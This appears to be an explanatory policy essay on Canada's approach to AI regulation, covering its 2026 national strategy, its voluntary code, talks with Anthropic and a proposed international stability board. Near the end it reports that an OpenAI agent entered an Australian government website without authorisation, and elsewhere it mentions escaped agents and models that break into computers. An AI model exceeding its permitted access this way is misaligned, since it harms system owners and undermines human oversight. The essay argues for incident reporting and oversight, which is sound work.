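Carney's government chose not to revive the AI part. Solomon took office promising not to "over-index" on regulation and said that Canada would not act alone if the United States and China were uninterested in governing AI, according to paNOW's *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025), a Canadian Press report. In December 2025 he was planning a narrower bill on privacy, with measures to protect children and fight deepfakes. He called his position a "sweet spot" between that of the United States and China and that of the European Union, which he thought regulated too much.

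The national strategy of June 2026 put more emphasis on safety. When Solomon described the coming strategy to the House of Commons ethics committee in February, its pillars were "build, empower and protect". When Carney launched it in June, trust came first, ahead of opportunity and sovereignty. He promised laws on privacy and online safety, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's transcript of the launch, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*. The laws would cover deepfakes, the information that AI systems collect about children, and surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to charge each customer a different price.

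These are real harms, and a Canadian parent may well care about them more than about frontier models. But none of the laws on Carney's list would require a company to test a frontier model before release, report an escaped agent or admit an inspector. Carney also promised to expand the AI Safety Institute so that it could evaluate the most capable models and track new risks, but the institute would have no stated power to make companies hand over their models.

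A witness before the House of Commons ethics committee put the objection more bluntly, saying that no legally binding AI safety rules protected consumers or humanity as a whole. The witness added that nobody would build a nuclear power plant without knowing how to control nuclear reactions. The EU's AI Act does bind the makers of the most capable models, so the claim about binding rules is too sweeping for the world as a whole, but it is close to true of Canada. The Canadian government has had a voluntary code for advanced generative AI since 2023. Signatories promise to assess and test their systems, but a company that breaks the promise faces no penalty.

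### How Ottawa deals with AI companies now

Without such a law, Canada relies on talks with AI companies. In April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model was raising fears of a wave of cyberattacks, a senator asked Solomon whether Canada could join Glasswing, Anthropic's programme letting selected organisations use the model to find flaws in their own systems. Solomon told the Senate that he had met Anthropic's senior leadership that morning and that they had discussed Mythos, Glasswing and the company's safety protocols.

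Solomon was confident that Canada could withstand the cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, citing "very productive dialogue" with Anthropic (Osman and Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says*). The AI Safety Institute also began looking at OpenAI's protocols (CTV News, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*).

This approach works quickly when a company wants to help, because a minister can get a meeting within days, whereas a law takes years. But the minister sees only what the company chooses to show him, and the company may have little choice itself. Two months after Solomon's talks with Anthropic, the company took its newest models offline in response to the US government's directive, and its good relations with Ottawa made no difference. A board would give Canada another way to get the same information, through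 other governments, but only if those governments had the power to obtain it.

Some of Ottawa's advisers want to keep the rules light. The Logic reported that the technology entrepreneur Daniel Debow thought any federal regulation should be "clear and lightweight" and ready within six months. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, recommended that Ottawa work out how existing laws apply to AI and set up a unit to help departments write rules for the sectors they oversee. Cohere would have to follow any stricter law, so Pineau has an interest in what Ottawa decides, but her plan would make use of what departments already know. The health department, for example, knows more about hospitals than an AI ministry would.

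Her plan would work less well for frontier models, because a model that can break into computers doesn't fall within any single sector. The plan would also leave Canada with no obvious regulator to send to a technology stability board, whereas Canada's banking supervisor can apply at home the measures it agrees to at the Financial Stability Board.

### Who wants Canada to lead?

Before Carney's call, some Canadian experts were asking the country to do more abroad. Paul Samson is president of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, the think tank where Robert Fay proposed a Digital Stability Board in 2019. He told the Canadian Press in December 2025 that representatives of other countries and international organisations wanted Canada to take a more active role but could not say so publicly. According to paNOW, some of these representatives were from countries outside the G7 that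 were looking for a better-connected "catalyst" to start the conversation.

Samson thought that Trump and the power of American technology companies had made Canada "a little bit shy", which fits Solomon's answer to reporters nine months later. Samson's example of a useful first subject, keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, was much narrower than a board. Governments could agree on that limit without building a laboratory or demanding a company's secrets.

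Also before the call, other experts, from AI policy organisations, met in the British High Commission in Ottawa and said that a coalition of "middle powers", perhaps led by Canada, should set guardrails. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported fear among them that the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. Carney has since tried to bring in Washington and Beijing as well. His plan would be harder to start than the experts' plan, but it would cover the companies that matter most.

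Heidi Tworek, a historian of public policy at the University of British Columbia, was more doubtful about the government's priorities. She said in the same Canadian Press report as Samson that the government was less focused on passing regulation because it was "much more concerned" about innovation, and she expected Trump's attitude to make regulation harder. Carney's call nine months later suggests his priorities had shifted somewhat, but the June strategy still aimed to add $200 billion to the economy.

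Carney sometimes overstates Canada's standing. At the launch of the strategy he called Canada "one of only four countries in the world with a large language model", which is probably the source of the four leading countries he mentioned in September at Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, since companies and institutes in South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, among others, have trained their own models. Canada's stronger claim to be heard rests on its researchers, its institute and a prime minister who used to run the body he wants to copy.

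### Asking abroad for what Canada lacks at home

Ottawa can be criticized for wanting an international body to evaluate frontier models while Canadian law lets a company release one without any evaluation. Canada had much more authority in finance, where its officials could point to their own rules when they recommended tougher banking rules to other countries. None of Canada's big banks failed in 2008 or needed the government to take a stake in it, partly because Canada limited their borrowing more strictly than the United States did.

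In September, Solomon defended Canada's record by pointing to the AI Safety Institute, the money for LawZero and the planned rules for chatbots. He said the government had "already taken a lot of action as these models move towards the frontier". These measures are all worthwhile, but they only partly answer the criticism because none of them requires a frontier company to do anything about a dangerous model.

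His earlier refusal to act alone is a better defence. A strict Canadian law would do little about models built in California or Hangzhou, and companies might keep their products out of a fairly small market. Canada would then lose access to the technology without becoming much safer. If many countries adopted the same rule at once, companies could not avoid it as easily. A government can therefore sincerely want a common rule that it would not adopt alone, as American banking regulators did in the 1980s.

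But the same argument would excuse every other country, and somebody has to go first. The EU did so with a market of 450 million people, and California did so with about as many people as Canada, though it has the advantage of being home to many of the companies. Canada could at least prepare a law that takes effect once a certain number of other countries have passed similar ones. This would cost Canadian companies nothing until then and would show other governments that Canada intends to apply the board's standards.

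Canada could also require incident reports without waiting for anyone else. Since 2018 Canadian law has required companies to report serious breaches of personal information to the privacy commissioner. That rule might well not cover a case like the one in Australia, where OpenAI's agent got into a government website but reached no personal information. Parliament could make companies report any unauthorised entry by their agents into Canadian computer systems. Few companies would leave the country over such a duty, and Canada would have incident reports to share with a board as soon as it started work.
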